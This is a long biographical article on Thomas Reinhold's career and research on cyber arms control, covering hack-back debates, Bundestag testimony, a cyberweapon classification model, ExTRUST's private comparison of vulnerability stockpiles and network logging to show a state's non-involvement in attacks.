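# Thomas Reinhold: career and work on arms control for cyberspace and military AI

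## Career: from computer science in Chemnitz to peace research in Frankfurt

Thomas Reinhold is a German computer scientist who works on arms control for cyberspace and military AI, which ranges from logistics and target selection to weapons that act without a human order. He is best known for technical proposals for how states could restrain their own hacking: a way to classify cyberweapons by measurable features, a system for shrinking states' secret stocks of attack tools, and a method for a state to show plausibly that it took no part in an attack. He also edited a 2022 book on military AI with Niklas Schörnig, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). Reinhold came to PRIF from a fellowship at a Hamburg institute and a doctorate at the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt.

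### The terms of the field

Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, development or use of weapons, which states accept to make war less likely or less destructive. In a textbook chapter with his doctoral supervisor, Christian Reuter, summarised in PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, Reinhold lists caps on the number of weapons and troops, disarmament "down to zero" and bans on particular weapons. According to PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), one of the main aims of arms control is stability in a crisis, which agreements support mostly by slowing decisions and keeping governments in contact. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it, usually by observing, counting or monitoring something.

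A cyberweapon is software that a state builds or uses to cause harm through computer systems. Stuxnet, sabotage software that security researchers revealed in 2010, is about as clear an example as exists. It attacked the industrial controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and changed the speed of the machines while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Experts dispute which less destructive programs count as cyberweapons.

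Stuxnet had to get through Microsoft Windows to reach the controllers. It relied on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in hardware or software that let an outsider make a system do things it should not. One of them was in the way Windows displayed shortcut icons. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of such a flaw. Here it was a doctored shortcut file on a USB stick, which ran the attackers' program as soon as somebody opened the folder. A stockpile is a collection of vulnerabilities and exploits that a state keeps secret for later use.

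Attribution means identifying who carried out a cyberattack and showing this credibly. Journalists and security researchers have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

Finally, dual use means having both civilian and military applications. The kinds of Windows computers and controllers that Stuxnet attacked also run ordinary factories, and the skill of finding flaws in them is useful both for repairing systems and for breaking into them. The defence industry drove most military innovation during the Cold War, according to PRIF Blog, but many of the technologies that matter most for weapons now come from civilian firms. This complicates verification. An inspector can count missiles in a silo, but a program like Stuxnet is a file that its owner can easily copy and keep on any computer.

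### Chemnitz and Hamburg

Reinhold studied computer science and psychology at TU Chemnitz, in Saxony. The combination fits his interests, as recorded by PEASEC, in how technology affects society and in the difficulties people have when interacting with computer systems. He then moved towards studying the militarisation of cyberspace, particularly disarmament and the role of attribution in international law.

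The CV in PRIF's *Dr Thomas Reinhold* begins in 2010, the year Stuxnet came to light. From then until 2018, he was a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), attached to its research without a regular post. IFSH studies the conditions for peace and security in Germany, Europe and beyond. Its arms control staff come from the social sciences, physics and history, according to IFSH's *Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg*. They also do advisory work, and IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* mentions close work with the federal government, international organisations, research centres and NGOs.

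Reinhold belonged to IFAR², the institute's interdisciplinary group on disarmament, arms control and risk technologies, which the physicist Götz Neuneck led. He worked on the consequences of turning cyberspace into a military domain and on measures that might keep the peace there. Neuneck seems to have been his group head more than his co-author, since PRIF's list of Reinhold's publications, which starts only in 2018, contains no joint work by the two. Reinhold kept a link to Hamburg after his fellowship ended, and IFSH published a policy brief by him in April 2019.

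During his Hamburg years he also became active outside research institutes, first as leader of the Cyberpeace campaign run by a German association of computer scientists. In 2017 he joined two expert networks. One was the Transatlantic Cyber Forum, organised by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, where he sat in working groups on national and international cybersecurity policy and on the regulation of AI. The other was the research advisory group of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel of former officials and internet experts that proposed rules of conduct for states and companies online. He remained in the advisory group until 2021, according to PRIF.

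In 2018 he wrote a memo for the commission, *Rethinking the Attribution Problem*. In it he proposed that a state under suspicion could offer plausible proof that it was not involved, as an alternative to making the victim prove who was guilty. Five years later that idea was one of the main parts of his doctorate.

Reinhold also wrote a conference paper that year with the political scientist Matthias Schulze on WannaCry, the malware that locked computers around the world in 2017 and spread using an exploit from the US National Security Agency's stockpile. They used game theory to examine why states fail to disclose the vulnerabilities they find. In the same year, he and Sven Herpig, a cybersecurity specialist at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, wrote a chapter on the credible attribution of Russian operations for the European Union's Institute for Security Studies.

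### Darmstadt

In 2018 Reinhold began a doctorate under Christian Reuter, who holds the chair of Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC) in the computer science department of TU Darmstadt. The chair applies computer science to questions of conflict and security, including the resilience of the computer-based infrastructure that a society depends on. In a TU Darmstadt interview, *Informatik für den Frieden* (2020), Reuter said such work was needed because harmful activity between states in cyberspace was becoming normal and cyber forces had become a new pillar of warfare alongside land, air, sea and space.

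Sources differ slightly on when Reinhold started at the chair. PRIF lists him as a doctoral candidate from 2018 and a part-time researcher from 2019. PEASEC lists him as a former research associate for 2018 to 2024, but the biography on the same page also says his employment began in 2019. He probably started the doctorate in 2018 and the job in 2019.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Thomas Reinhold*, a short biography from his doctoral years, lists his research topics as IT-based measures for the arms control of military activities in cyberspace and the militarisation of AI. Reinhold was looking for tools that a programmer could build, whereas most writing on cyber arms control comes from lawyers and political scientists.

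He defended his dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, on 15 September 2023, completing the requirements for the German doctorate in natural sciences (Dr. rer. nat.). PEASEC lists Reuter as supervisor and first referee, and Volker Roth, who heads the Secure Identity group at the Free University of Berlin, as second referee. The other examiners were Thomas Schneider, a specialist in cryptography and privacy who had co-authored the paper on reducing stockpiles, and Jörn Kohlhammer, who works on the visual analysis of data. Andreas Koch, whose field is embedded systems, chaired the panel. The university's repository holds a 2023 preprint of the dissertation, and PEASEC dates Springer Vieweg's book edition to 2024.

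Reuter is by far Reinhold's most frequent co-author. Reuter co-wrote all eight papers that PEASEC selects as the output of Reinhold's doctorate, and twelve of the roughly thirty works that PRIF lists for 2018 to 2023. The two also wrote several chapters of *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, a textbook that Reuter edits, which appeared in 2019 and again in 2024. Their chapters cover arms control, verification and the move from cyber war to cyber peace, and the 2024 edition adds one on AI in cyberweapons. Their journal articles appeared in an engineering journal, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, and in German journals of peace research and foreign policy.

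Helene Pleil, a researcher at the Digital Society Institute of the Berlin business school ESMT, wrote *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023) with Reinhold and Reuter, based on interviews with experts. ESMT Berlin's press release on her work with Darmstadt colleagues, *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), lists the main obstacles as the speed of technical change, a lack of political will, the absence of uniform definitions and the dual use of cyber tools. Reinhold's work concentrates heavily on technical measures, but a computer scientist can do much about only some of these obstacles.

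Reinhold also studied the internet's physical infrastructure with Jonas Franken, another Darmstadt researcher. Seabed cables carry most of the data that passes between countries and continents, and a state with only one or two connections has little backup if a cable breaks. In 2022, Franken, Reinhold, Lilian Reichert and Reuter published a comparison of how exposed different states are to such a failure. PEASEC counts the paper among those of the doctorate.

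A second study followed in 2025, by Franken, Reinhold, Timon Dörnfeld and Reuter, on why some countries have so many more connections than others. Earlier research had suggested a number of reasons without testing them statistically. The four assembled 4,916 observations, each covering one country in one year, and used regression analysis to see which national characteristics went together with the number of active and planned cable connections. According to the abstract that PEASEC reproduces, several had a significant influence:

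- population and economic output;
- the fragility of the state, and conflict;
- the risk of earthquakes, and the presence of neighbouring territories.

Nearly all coastal and island countries now have some access to the network, so the inequality is in how many spare routes they have. The method can show which traits go with having more cables, but not what investors in any particular project were thinking. Neither study is directly about arms control, but both deal with how much damage an attack on shared infrastructure would do and to whom, which arms control has to take into account.

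### Frankfurt

Reinhold had already joined PRIF in 2023, the year of his defence. The institute was founded in 1970 and has belonged to the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded German research institutes, since 2009. Until 2023 it used the German abbreviation HSFK. It is a foundation under public law, funded by the federal government and the state of Hesse. It combines basic research on peace and conflict with advice to politicians and the public.

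His post was in the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), which PRIF runs with TU Darmstadt and the Justus Liebig University in Giessen. PRIF announced the cluster on 26 September 2023, eleven days after the defence, in *Neue Technologien verstehen und Rüstungskontrolle stärken* (2023). Germany's Federal Foreign Office funds it from 2023 to 2027, according to PRIF's *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026). The cluster's task is to study new developments in science and technology across disciplines and recommend ways to strengthen arms control.

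Its website, which carries CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), lists three research areas: chemical and biological weapons control, emerging disruptive technologies, and science for nuclear diplomacy. Reinhold's subjects are closest to the second. The division of labour is perhaps clearest in the chemical and biological group, which Peter Schreiner, a professor of organic chemistry in Giessen, leads with Una Jakob of PRIF, according to PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*.

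Reinhold at first kept his affiliation in Darmstadt after moving to Frankfurt. PEASEC describes the CNTR position as part of a joint project of PRIF and the chair, and an older version of the same profile, PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, lists him as a current research associate with a Darmstadt address. If the newer heading is right, that affiliation ended in 2024. He and Reuter continued to work together afterwards.

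The cluster has been working at a poor time for arms control, which PRIF Blog described in November 2026 as "at best, in a coma". It attributed this mainly to politics: American disinterest after 2001, Russian treaty violations in the 2010s and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CNTR has responded by looking for knowledge that states could use even where no treaty is in force. The 2026 edition of its yearly *CNTR Monitor* covered verification "with and without treaties", and PRIF mentions satellite images, AI for sorting and evaluating data, quantum sensors for inspections and methods for tracing genetically modified material to its origin.

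In its press release for the 2025 issue, on AI and global security, PRIF (2025) names Reinhold as one of sixteen authors, along with Reuter and Schörnig. The April 2024 version of his PRIF entry lists him as a researcher in the cluster since 2023, and *Dr Thomas Reinhold*, an undated profile from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the same post. November 2025 is therefore the last firm date for his work there. In 2026 he published a chapter with Reuter and Jasmin Haunschild on what civil society can contribute to the security of critical infrastructure. PEASEC lists it under the CNTR project, which suggests that the connection has lasted.

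## Public advice on military hacking, and teaching

### The responsibility of computer scientists

Reinhold argues that computer scientists share responsibility for what states do with their technology. He made the case most fully in *Zur Verantwortung der Informatik in einer technologisierten Gesellschaft* (Reinhold, 2016), an essay in the German journal *S+F*. The issue is dated 2016 but went to press in February 2017. He began with modern societies' dependence on digital technology, writing that access to networks and software, and control over them, increasingly determine who can take part in public life, how an economy develops and how secure a country is.

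Reinhold's next premise is that governments have noticed this. He cited a 2013 study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that counted 47 states with military programmes for cyberspace. Ten of them, including Germany, appeared to have offensive units or to be building them. Attacks are hard to contain because a computer often controls other machines and malware can spread from it to unintended targets.

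The argument then depends on the fact that people made all of cyberspace. Physicists could warn about nuclear fission but could not change how it works, whereas computer scientists write the rules by which networks run. They are often also the only people able to check what a system does, since ordinary users cannot see how much data a service collects or who reads it. Reinhold concluded that computer scientists have a power over their field that earlier scientists lacked, and a matching duty. Exercising that power takes time, however. In the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2021), the naval officer Robert Koch pointed out that IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, had run alongside the old one for more than twenty years.

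Reinhold's last premise is that the profession neglects this duty. He wrote that computer scientists look for the best technical solution to a problem and that their training rarely covers the consequences. As evidence he pointed to the very modest success of campaigns against the military use of cyberspace, citing in a footnote the one he was leading. This is weak support, since a campaign can fail for political reasons that have little to do with how universities teach programming. His historical examples are better. The physicists of the Göttingen Declaration spoke out in 1957 against nuclear weapons for the West German army, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and early critic of artificial intelligence, urged people to think about how they wanted to use computers.

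Reinhold asked for several things in practice:

- open software and simple encryption, so that people control their own data;
- a decision by security specialists to report the flaws they find instead of selling them;
- international meetings of computer scientists on these subjects, like the Pugwash conferences at which physicists have discussed nuclear dangers for decades;
- research on whether methods that companies use to license and authenticate software could also limit the spread of cyberweapons.

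He also suggested using IPv6 to make military computers identifiable while keeping civilians anonymous. States could then monitor whether others kept their promises, or open their own networks to inspection in a crisis. This idea is close to his later proposal for how a state could show it was not involved in an attack.

Engineers do not decide policy, however, and a government that wants an attack tool can overrule its programmers or hire others. Reinhold did not address this objection in the essay, but a reply can be drawn from a shorter article he wrote for FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), in which he left treaties to politicians and the means of checking them to technicians. Governments responded to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with agreements that needed verification. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit an enrichment plant and check quantities of material,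 but nobody has an equivalent for software. Reinhold argued that if computer scientists design cyberspace, it is their job to develop verification methods for it.

This answers part of the objection. A government cannot sign a verifiable agreement if no method of verification exists, so technical work can give it more options. Governments may still not want the method once they have it. Reinhold conceded that many of his questions might have no satisfactory answer.

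### The Cyberpeace campaign

According to PRIF, Reinhold led the Cyberpeace campaign of FIfF, the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Societal Responsibility, from 2015 to 2017. FIfF has been active since 1984, and its profile, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, puts its membership at about 700. FIfF-Kommunikation (2013) had called for "Cyberpeace" before Reinhold led the campaign. The bridge foundation funded the campaign, whose partners included the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association.

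FIfF made fourteen demands of politicians. Six concerned war directly: no pre-emptive or offensive strikes in cyberspace, a purely defensive security policy, disarmament, no conventional military response to a cyberattack, a Geneva Convention for cyberspace and a government peace initiative. Five were about protecting civilian systems through mandatory disclosure of vulnerabilities, safer critical infrastructure, cybersecurity centres, support for young IT experts, and free and open-source software. The other three were for democratic internet governance, legal online protest and less military language in politics. FIfF's long-term aim was an international ban on offensive cyberweapons.

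The peace campaign treated surveillance and war as one problem because intelligence services and armed forces need the same flaws in ordinary software to spy on people and carry out attacks. Leaving those flaws unfixed also exposes hospitals and waterworks, so the campaign put a lot of effort into disclosure and software quality.

In 2015 the association FIfF appealed to the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, to renounce cyberweapons for the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr (*Frau von der Leyen, verzichten Sie auf Cyberwaffen für die Bundeswehr!*). The Bundeswehr instead set up a separate command for cyberspace. Reinhold wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2021 that, despite many public and parliamentary questions, it was still unclear how far this command could develop and use offensive tools.

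### Hacking back

By 2017 the German government was considering whether to strike back at hackers' computers. The interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, wanted the power to destroy enemy servers if necessary, and compared it to the shot that police may fire to save a life. In *Digitale Gegenangriffe*, Reinhold and Schulze (2017) examined such "hack backs", offensive operations against the source of an earlier attack. By then Schulze had joined SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin.

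A hack back breaks into a computer in somebody else's network. Much of what people call active defence does not involve this. For example, a defender can set up decoy systems, known as honeypots, and watch what an intruder does there, or hide a beacon in a document that reports its location after a thief has copied it.

The two authors found some good reasons for doing so. Firewalls and virus scanners seldom stop a well-funded group for long, and police can learn a lot from a criminal's server. In 2015 the FBI took over the server of Playpen, a network for sharing images of child abuse, and kept it running for 13 days, identifying more than 8,000 computer addresses in 120 countries. The operation was controversial, partly because the FBI let the illegal material circulate, but destroying the server immediately would have destroyed the evidence.

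Their main objection was about timing. Attackers usually work through a chain of hijacked computers whose owners are unaware of it. Victims take 150 to 200 days on average to recognise an attack, and only then can attribution begin. A state that hits back quickly may knock out a hijacked computer that belongs to a hospital. If it waits until it is sure who attacked, its action may no longer count as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they read as requiring an immediate response.

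Haste also makes a counterattack less likely to work. Planning for Stuxnet probably began in 2005 and included building a replica of the Iranian centrifuge plant. Avalanche, a large network of hijacked computers, was built to switch to another server whenever one failed, so a strike on a single machine would have achieved nothing. Police closed it in 2016 without hacking anything, by getting court orders for hosting companies in several countries at the same moment.

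To react faster, a state would need a stockpile of vulnerabilities matched in advance to the systems of every likely opponent. A single complex flaw can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of euros. Reinhold and Schulze also cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that an undisclosed vulnerability stays usable for 6.9 years on average, and inferred that states would have to keep renewing their stockpiles. But nearly seven years is rather long, and a government could equally take the figure as a reason to start a stockpile. Their point about theft is stronger, because leaks had just made NSA and CIA attack tools public.

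They were more cautious about escalation. States have hacked each other for years and have seldom escalated. Whether they do depends largely on the damage and on whether the two countries are already in conflict. But no state can show others that its hack-back tools are only for defence, since the same tools work just as well for a first strike.

They doubted that destructive counterattacks were useful. International law would most plausibly permit one after a massive attack, when there is also the least time to find the right target. They preferred honeypots and specialist teams that track intruders, and thought police and intelligence services should prioritize gathering information over destroying servers. If politicians allowed hack backs anyway, these should be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, with an international procedure to protect evidence.

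Germany did not settle the question quickly. Schulze noted in *Cyber Deterrence is Overrated* (2019) that German operators still had no legal mandate for disruptive operations abroad in peacetime. A memo from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025) still called for a more systematic comparison of what such measures achieve.

### Evidence to the Bundestag

The defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, invited Reinhold and six other experts to a public hearing on the law of military cyber operations. His written statement is dated 14 December 2020, the hearing's original date. The committee postponed the hearing several times because of the pandemic and held it on 15 March 2021. Reinhold attended in person.

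In *Stellungnahme von Thomas Reinhold für den Verteidigungsausschuss am 14.12.2020*, Reinhold (2020) raised seven concerns, most of which rest on the technical point that almost nobody can spy on a well-protected computer passively. The valuable targets are deep inside networks, so an intruder has to break into other machines on the way, alter them and erase the traces. Any of these machines may then fail, and an outsider cannot tell what depends on it. Even reconnaissance can therefore cause damage or, in a bad case, deaths.

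He concluded that reconnaissance might conflict with Article 26 of the German constitution, which prohibits acts intended to disturb the peace between nations. This is the weakest step in the statement, because an accident during espionage does not obviously involve that intention. Reinhold had said at the start that he was not a lawyer.

The Bundestag must consent before German forces take part in armed operations abroad, and at the hearing the committee wanted to know what this means for hacking. Reinhold made no recommendation on this in his statement, but he asked for parliamentary control of the intelligence work behind such operations. He told the committee that forces that want to react quickly need information about foreign systems in peacetime, and that collecting it would presumably fall to the foreign intelligence service, the BND, leading to permanent cooperation between the BND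 and the Bundeswehr. Sven Herpig, his co-author on Russian operations, went further and said that both reconnaissance and attacks in cyberspace should require parliament's approval, perhaps with a simplified procedure for reconnaissance.

He warned that reliable attribution often takes months and depends on access to computers in other countries. Attackers also plant false clues, so a hasty response may hit an uninvolved state. He recommended better agreements between states on tracing attacks, and more pressure on governments to stop attacks launched from their territory. In *Internationale Kooperationsrichtlinien*, Reinhold similarly argues that the main obstacle is a lack of international rules, compatible with democratic values, for storing and exchanging connection data. Elmar Padilla of the Fraunhofer research organisation also told the committee that attribution was perhaps the most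 urgent problem, but he wanted proof that no attacker could deny.

More broadly, Reinhold advised putting defence first, because Germany has too few IT specialists and those who prepare attacks are unavailable to protect civilian systems. He also asked the government to fund research on arms control for cyberspace, where suitable technical methods existed "at best as concepts".

Koch, who spoke for the defence ministry, disagreed. He considered offensive capabilities indispensable because no defence is perfect, and he said that a cyberattack could switch off a power station temporarily, whereas a missile would destroy it. Reinhold had already argued in his statement that calling such tools "surgical" had no empirical support. Koch also opposed a duty to disclose every vulnerability. WannaCry and NotPetya, another destructive program of 2017, spread with a stolen NSA exploit, but Microsoft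 had already released a patch that many users had not installed.

Reinhold mentioned the same repair in a footnote, so he and Koch disagreed mainly about what to conclude from it. Koch was right that disclosure does not protect a computer whose owner ignores updates. But the NSA told Microsoft only after the theft, and an earlier warning would have given everyone more time.

### Later policy writing

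His essay had named German companies among the suppliers of surveillance technology to repressive states. In 2021 he returned to the subject in a paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation on the limits and weaknesses of German and European export controls. In 2023 he and Reuter published an article on military cyber activities in Russia's war against Ukraine, as a contribution to the debate on how to contain a cyberwar. That year he and thirteen others also wrote a Greenpeace study on the record of Germany's arms control initiatives.

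### The Darmstadt course

The responsibility essay ended with a call for more ethics in the training of IT specialists. A course at TU Darmstadt, "Information Technology for Peace and Security", partly meets that call. Its lectures and exercises bring together students of computer science, IT security and information systems and students of peace and conflict research, which Darmstadt teaches jointly with Goethe University Frankfurt.

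Reuter, Thea Riebe, Jasmin Haunschild, Reinhold and Stefka Schmid described their experience with the course in a German journal article in 2022, and again in English in the 2024 edition of the textbook. According to PEASEC, some of the individual disciplines had established courses and textbooks, but the area where computer science and peace research meet had none, so the teachers had to create much of the material themselves.

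Reinhold contributed most clearly to that material through the chapters he wrote with Reuter for the textbook, which has the same name as the course. "From Cyber War to Cyber Peace" looks at how states dealt with earlier military technologies and includes the FIfF campaign as an example of a social initiative. "Arms Control and its Applicability to Cyberspace" introduces existing agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods.

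"Verification in Cyberspace" compares the problem with inspecting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggests that because people built cyberspace, they could adjust its technical rules to make military activity easier to check, and it looks for features of computer systems that an inspector could measure. The chapter on AI in cyberweapons covers how AI makes attribution and arms control harder and how it might help inspectors.

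## The doctoral research: three technical proposals for restraint between states

In his dissertation, Reinhold asked how to develop measures that would calm conflicts between states in cyberspace and bring cyberweapons under arms control. He proposed ways to classify cyberweapons, reduce stockpiles of them and show that a state was not involved in a cyberattack. In 2023 he described these proposals as proofs of concept at best, and the logging system for the third had been designed but not yet built.

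### Why counting fails

Inspectors under older treaties count weapons, compare the totals with agreed limits and watch factories. Deletion of software is hard to verify, because a state that deletes a program in front of inspectors may have copies elsewhere, perhaps on a server in a country outside the treaty. Production is also hard to spot. One expert told Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter in an interview that most military chemical weapons programmes need large plants and hundreds or thousands of tons of material, whereas on the cyber side "it could literally be one laptop".

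Reinhold found that inspectors could measure a computing facility's power supply, cooling, network bandwidth and maintenance staff, all of which are hard to hide. A sudden change in them may mean that a state is expanding its capacity, but they reveal very little about what the computers are doing. Monitoring network traffic would reveal more, though Reinhold expected states to be less willing to accept inspections the further inspectors looked into their systems.

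States also have no agreed definition of what they would be limiting. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of international law by independent experts working for a NATO-accredited centre, defines cyberweapons by the injury or destruction they can cause through their design, use or intended use. Reinhold and Reuter objected that most such definitions depend on an attack's effects or the intentions behind it. Effects become clear only afterwards and outsiders can usually only guess at intentions, but arms control requires states to decide whether software is a weapon before anybody uses it.

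### Recognising a cyberweapon before its use

In 2021, Reinhold and Reuter published their assessment model, which groups sixteen technical features of malicious software under seven indicators. An assessor with access to the code and its documentation marks each feature as present, partly present, absent or unknown, and then judges the software on each indicator. The table shows their findings for Stuxnet.

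| Indicator | What the assessor wants to know | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Means of propagation | Does it spread at random or towards a chosen target? | Spread by itself, but did harm only at the target |
| Autonomy | Do people steer it, or do built-in rules? | Mostly built-in rules, since the plant had no internet connection |
| Control | Can its operators stop it? | Barely; an automatic stop to its spread was faulty |
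| Infrastructure | Which servers and communication channels does it need? | Several channels, but it could work without them |
| Quality of the break-in | How rare are its exploits? | Several exploits for flaws that no manufacturer had yet repaired, and detailed knowledge of the plant |
| Direct effect | What is the worst that its programmers built it to do? | Physical damage, fast in an early version and slow in a later one |
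| Unintended effects | How well did they test and contain it? | Probably careful testing, but other attackers could reuse its exploits |

The early version of Stuxnet closed valves to build up pressure in the centrifuges, and the later one changed their speed. Before acting, the malware compared the control equipment it found with a built-in description of the equipment at Natanz. Reinhold and Reuter concluded that Stuxnet was a cyberweapon.

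They reached the same verdict on TRITON, which attackers used in 2017 against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Stuxnet ran largely by itself, while people operated TRITON by hand, so the indicators do not add up to a score. They gave the most weight to long preparation, a specific target and the ability to damage it, so they excluded Emotet, a criminal program that stole passwords and installed other malware on any computer it could reach. They compared Emotet to "digital vandalism".

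By the authors' own account, NotPetya would presumably fall outside the category too, because it spread indiscriminately, although it did far more economic damage than most carefully aimed attacks. A treaty built on the model might therefore restrict precise tools more tightly than indiscriminate ones, even though the indiscriminate ones are more dangerous to civilians.

The test was also lenient. Reinhold and Reuter worked from reports that security companies and government agencies had written after the attacks, though they tried to use only details that an authority could have obtained beforehand. They chose two programs that people already regarded as weapons and one that people did not, and the model's results matched public opinion each time. They called the test an illustration and left systematic testing to later research.

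The practical difficulty is that somebody has to examine a tool before its owner uses it, and states keep such tools secret. The authors replied that they had export control in mind. A company that wants to sell sensitive goods abroad must already submit technical documents to an authority, such as Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, and the same authority could ask for code samples. This is a good answer for commercial suppliers, but it does not cover software that an intelligence service writes for itself, because no export office sees it.

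### Comparing stockpiles without opening them

ExTRUST, the system for reducing stockpiles, addresses the hoarding of vulnerabilities, which Reinhold and Schulze described in their 2018 paper on WannaCry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose that two states each know of flaws in common software. If both report them to the manufacturers, everyone's computers become safer and each state scores 2. If both keep quiet, each scores 1. If only one reports, it scores 0 and the other scores 3, because the other can still attack with the flaws it kept secret.

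Keeping quiet is then better whatever the other state does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Both states therefore keep quiet and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so they don't measure how much security a state gives up.

EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya, shows how much damage a lost exploit can do. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years, and former employees described the intelligence it yielded as extraordinary. After the leak, WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems in more than 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments and operations. One estimate put the cost of NotPetya at $892 million. The exploit also harmed the country it was meant to protect, with the American delivery company FedEx alone expecting to lose about $300 million.

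Reinhold and Schulze suggested several ways to change the incentives. Allies could share vulnerabilities, and governments could set legal limits on how long an agency may keep a vulnerability secret. States and companies could jointly buy up the vulnerabilities on the market. At a minimum, a state whose stockpile has been stolen should warn the manufacturers. But a time limit is hard to enforce between rivals, because neither can see what the other is keeping.

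In 2023 Reinhold, Philipp Kühn, Daniel Günther, Thomas Schneider and Reuter proposed starting with the vulnerabilities that more than one state already holds. A secret is worth less if a rival has it too, and the rival may use it first. The problem is how to find these common items, since a state that shows its list to others gives away everything on it. ExTRUST is meant to work as follows:

1. Each state writes a description of each vulnerability in a standard form that a computer can read.
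2. It disguises the descriptions and enters them into a joint calculation.
3. The calculation compares the disguised entries.
4. If two entries match, only the states that submitted them find out.
5. Those states can then consider telling the manufacturer, who repairs the flaw for everybody.

The standard form has to be precise, because two states that have never spoken about a flaw must describe it identically. Too little detail would make different flaws look the same, while too much could give the same flaw two descriptions, causing the system to miss the match. The team built its identifier from existing schemes for classifying software flaws and tried to balance these two risks.

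The comparison uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing it to each other. In a simplified example with four-digit codes, states A and B both know the same flaw, whose code is 1011.

A picks a random number, say 0010, and combines it with the code digit by digit, writing 0 where the two digits agree and 1 where they differ. This gives 1001. A keeps 0010 and sends 1001 to B, which learns nothing from it, because any code could have produced that number. B does the same with its own random number, 1100. It keeps 1100 and sends the result, 0111, to A.

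Each state now holds two numbers and combines them by the same rule. A combines 0010 with 0111, B combines 1001 with 1100, and both get 0101. The results are equal only when the original codes are equal, so the states have found a match.

However, they must not show each other these results, because if the results differed, A could work out B's code from the difference. The last comparison therefore needs a further cryptographic step that reveals only whether the results match.

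If states simply exchanged digital fingerprints of their descriptions, an opponent could generate all the plausible descriptions and check which fingerprints match, because standard descriptions allow a limited number of combinations. The team considered such brute-force attacks, dishonest participants and attempts to alter the data, and reported that ExTRUST could withstand them. They rejected secure areas inside computer chips, a common alternative, because states would have to trust the countries that make the chips.

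ExTRUST needs no central authority, and states can join or leave at any time. The team judged it fast enough for arms control, although results are not instant. That seems right, since governments would probably take much longer to decide what to do about a match.

The larger problems are political. A state can secretly leave its best exploits out of the comparison. Even if it is honest, the comparison reveals only shared vulnerabilities, and the ones a state values most are probably those its rivals lack. A match also does not oblige anyone to disclose the flaw. State A could protect its own computers and keep using the flaw against a third country that has not discovered it. The 2018 dilemma is therefore only weaker, not resolved, for shared vulnerabilities.

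Reinhold's general reply was that a small gain in security is better than none, and that states accept small concessions more easily and may go further later. He acknowledged that this goes against the habits of computer scientists, who tend to see a system as either secure or insecure. He also remarks in the thesis abstract, which PEASEC reproduces, that engineers seldom deliberately restrict a technology to serve a larger goal. His argument is fairly persuasive here, because every flaw that two states agree to report is also repaired for hospitals and companies. ExTRUST's potential depends on how much the states' stockpiles overlap. The team thought several states probably hold some of the same exploits, but nobody outside the agencies can check.

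### Showing that a state was not involved

The third design develops the idea from Reinhold's 2018 memo that a suspected state could offer evidence of its innocence. It is meant for the period when attribution is unfinished but the victim's government feels it must respond. In a 2023 article, Reinhold and Reuter had in mind rivals such as India and Pakistan, which distrust each other and have few ways to communicate in a crisis.

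They proposed that states keep a record of all connections between the outside world and the networks of their armed forces and intelligence services. They left out civilian networks so that the system could not become a tool of mass surveillance. The recording would take place at the gateways, the points where data enters or leaves a network. For each connection, the gateway would store:

- the time at which it opened and closed;
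- the address at the other end;
- the amount of data and, if available, the kind of application it was for.

It would not store the content. To detect intruders, many networks already collect the information it would store, so the main change would be to keep that information longer and protect it better.

How long states need to keep records depends on how quickly victims notice attacks. Reinhold and Reuter cited the security company Mandiant, which reported that victims worldwide took an average of 146 days to notice an attack in 2016 and 56 days in 2019. In Europe and the Middle East, the 2016 average was 469 days. A state that deleted its records after two months would have had no records left to show in many of these cases.

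The system would cryptographically sign records as they come in, so that any later change or deletion could be detected. It would also sign a fingerprint of the recording rules, because otherwise an official could tell the gateway to ignore certain addresses and produce a validly signed record with the important parts missing.

Suppose someone attacks a power company from a computer in a neutral country, and the company's government suspects a rival state. The rival hands over its records of network connections for the period of the attack. The accusing government, or a neutral body such as a UN institution, searches them for connections to the power company and to the computer in the neutral country. If none fits the attack in time and volume, the accusation becomes less plausible. The rival can shorten the addresses in the records so that they identify a network but not a single machine,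 which hides some of its internal structure.

Its records may still expose a different operation, perhaps against a third state, which would make many governments reluctant to hand them over. Reinhold and Reuter thought shortened addresses would partly solve this problem.

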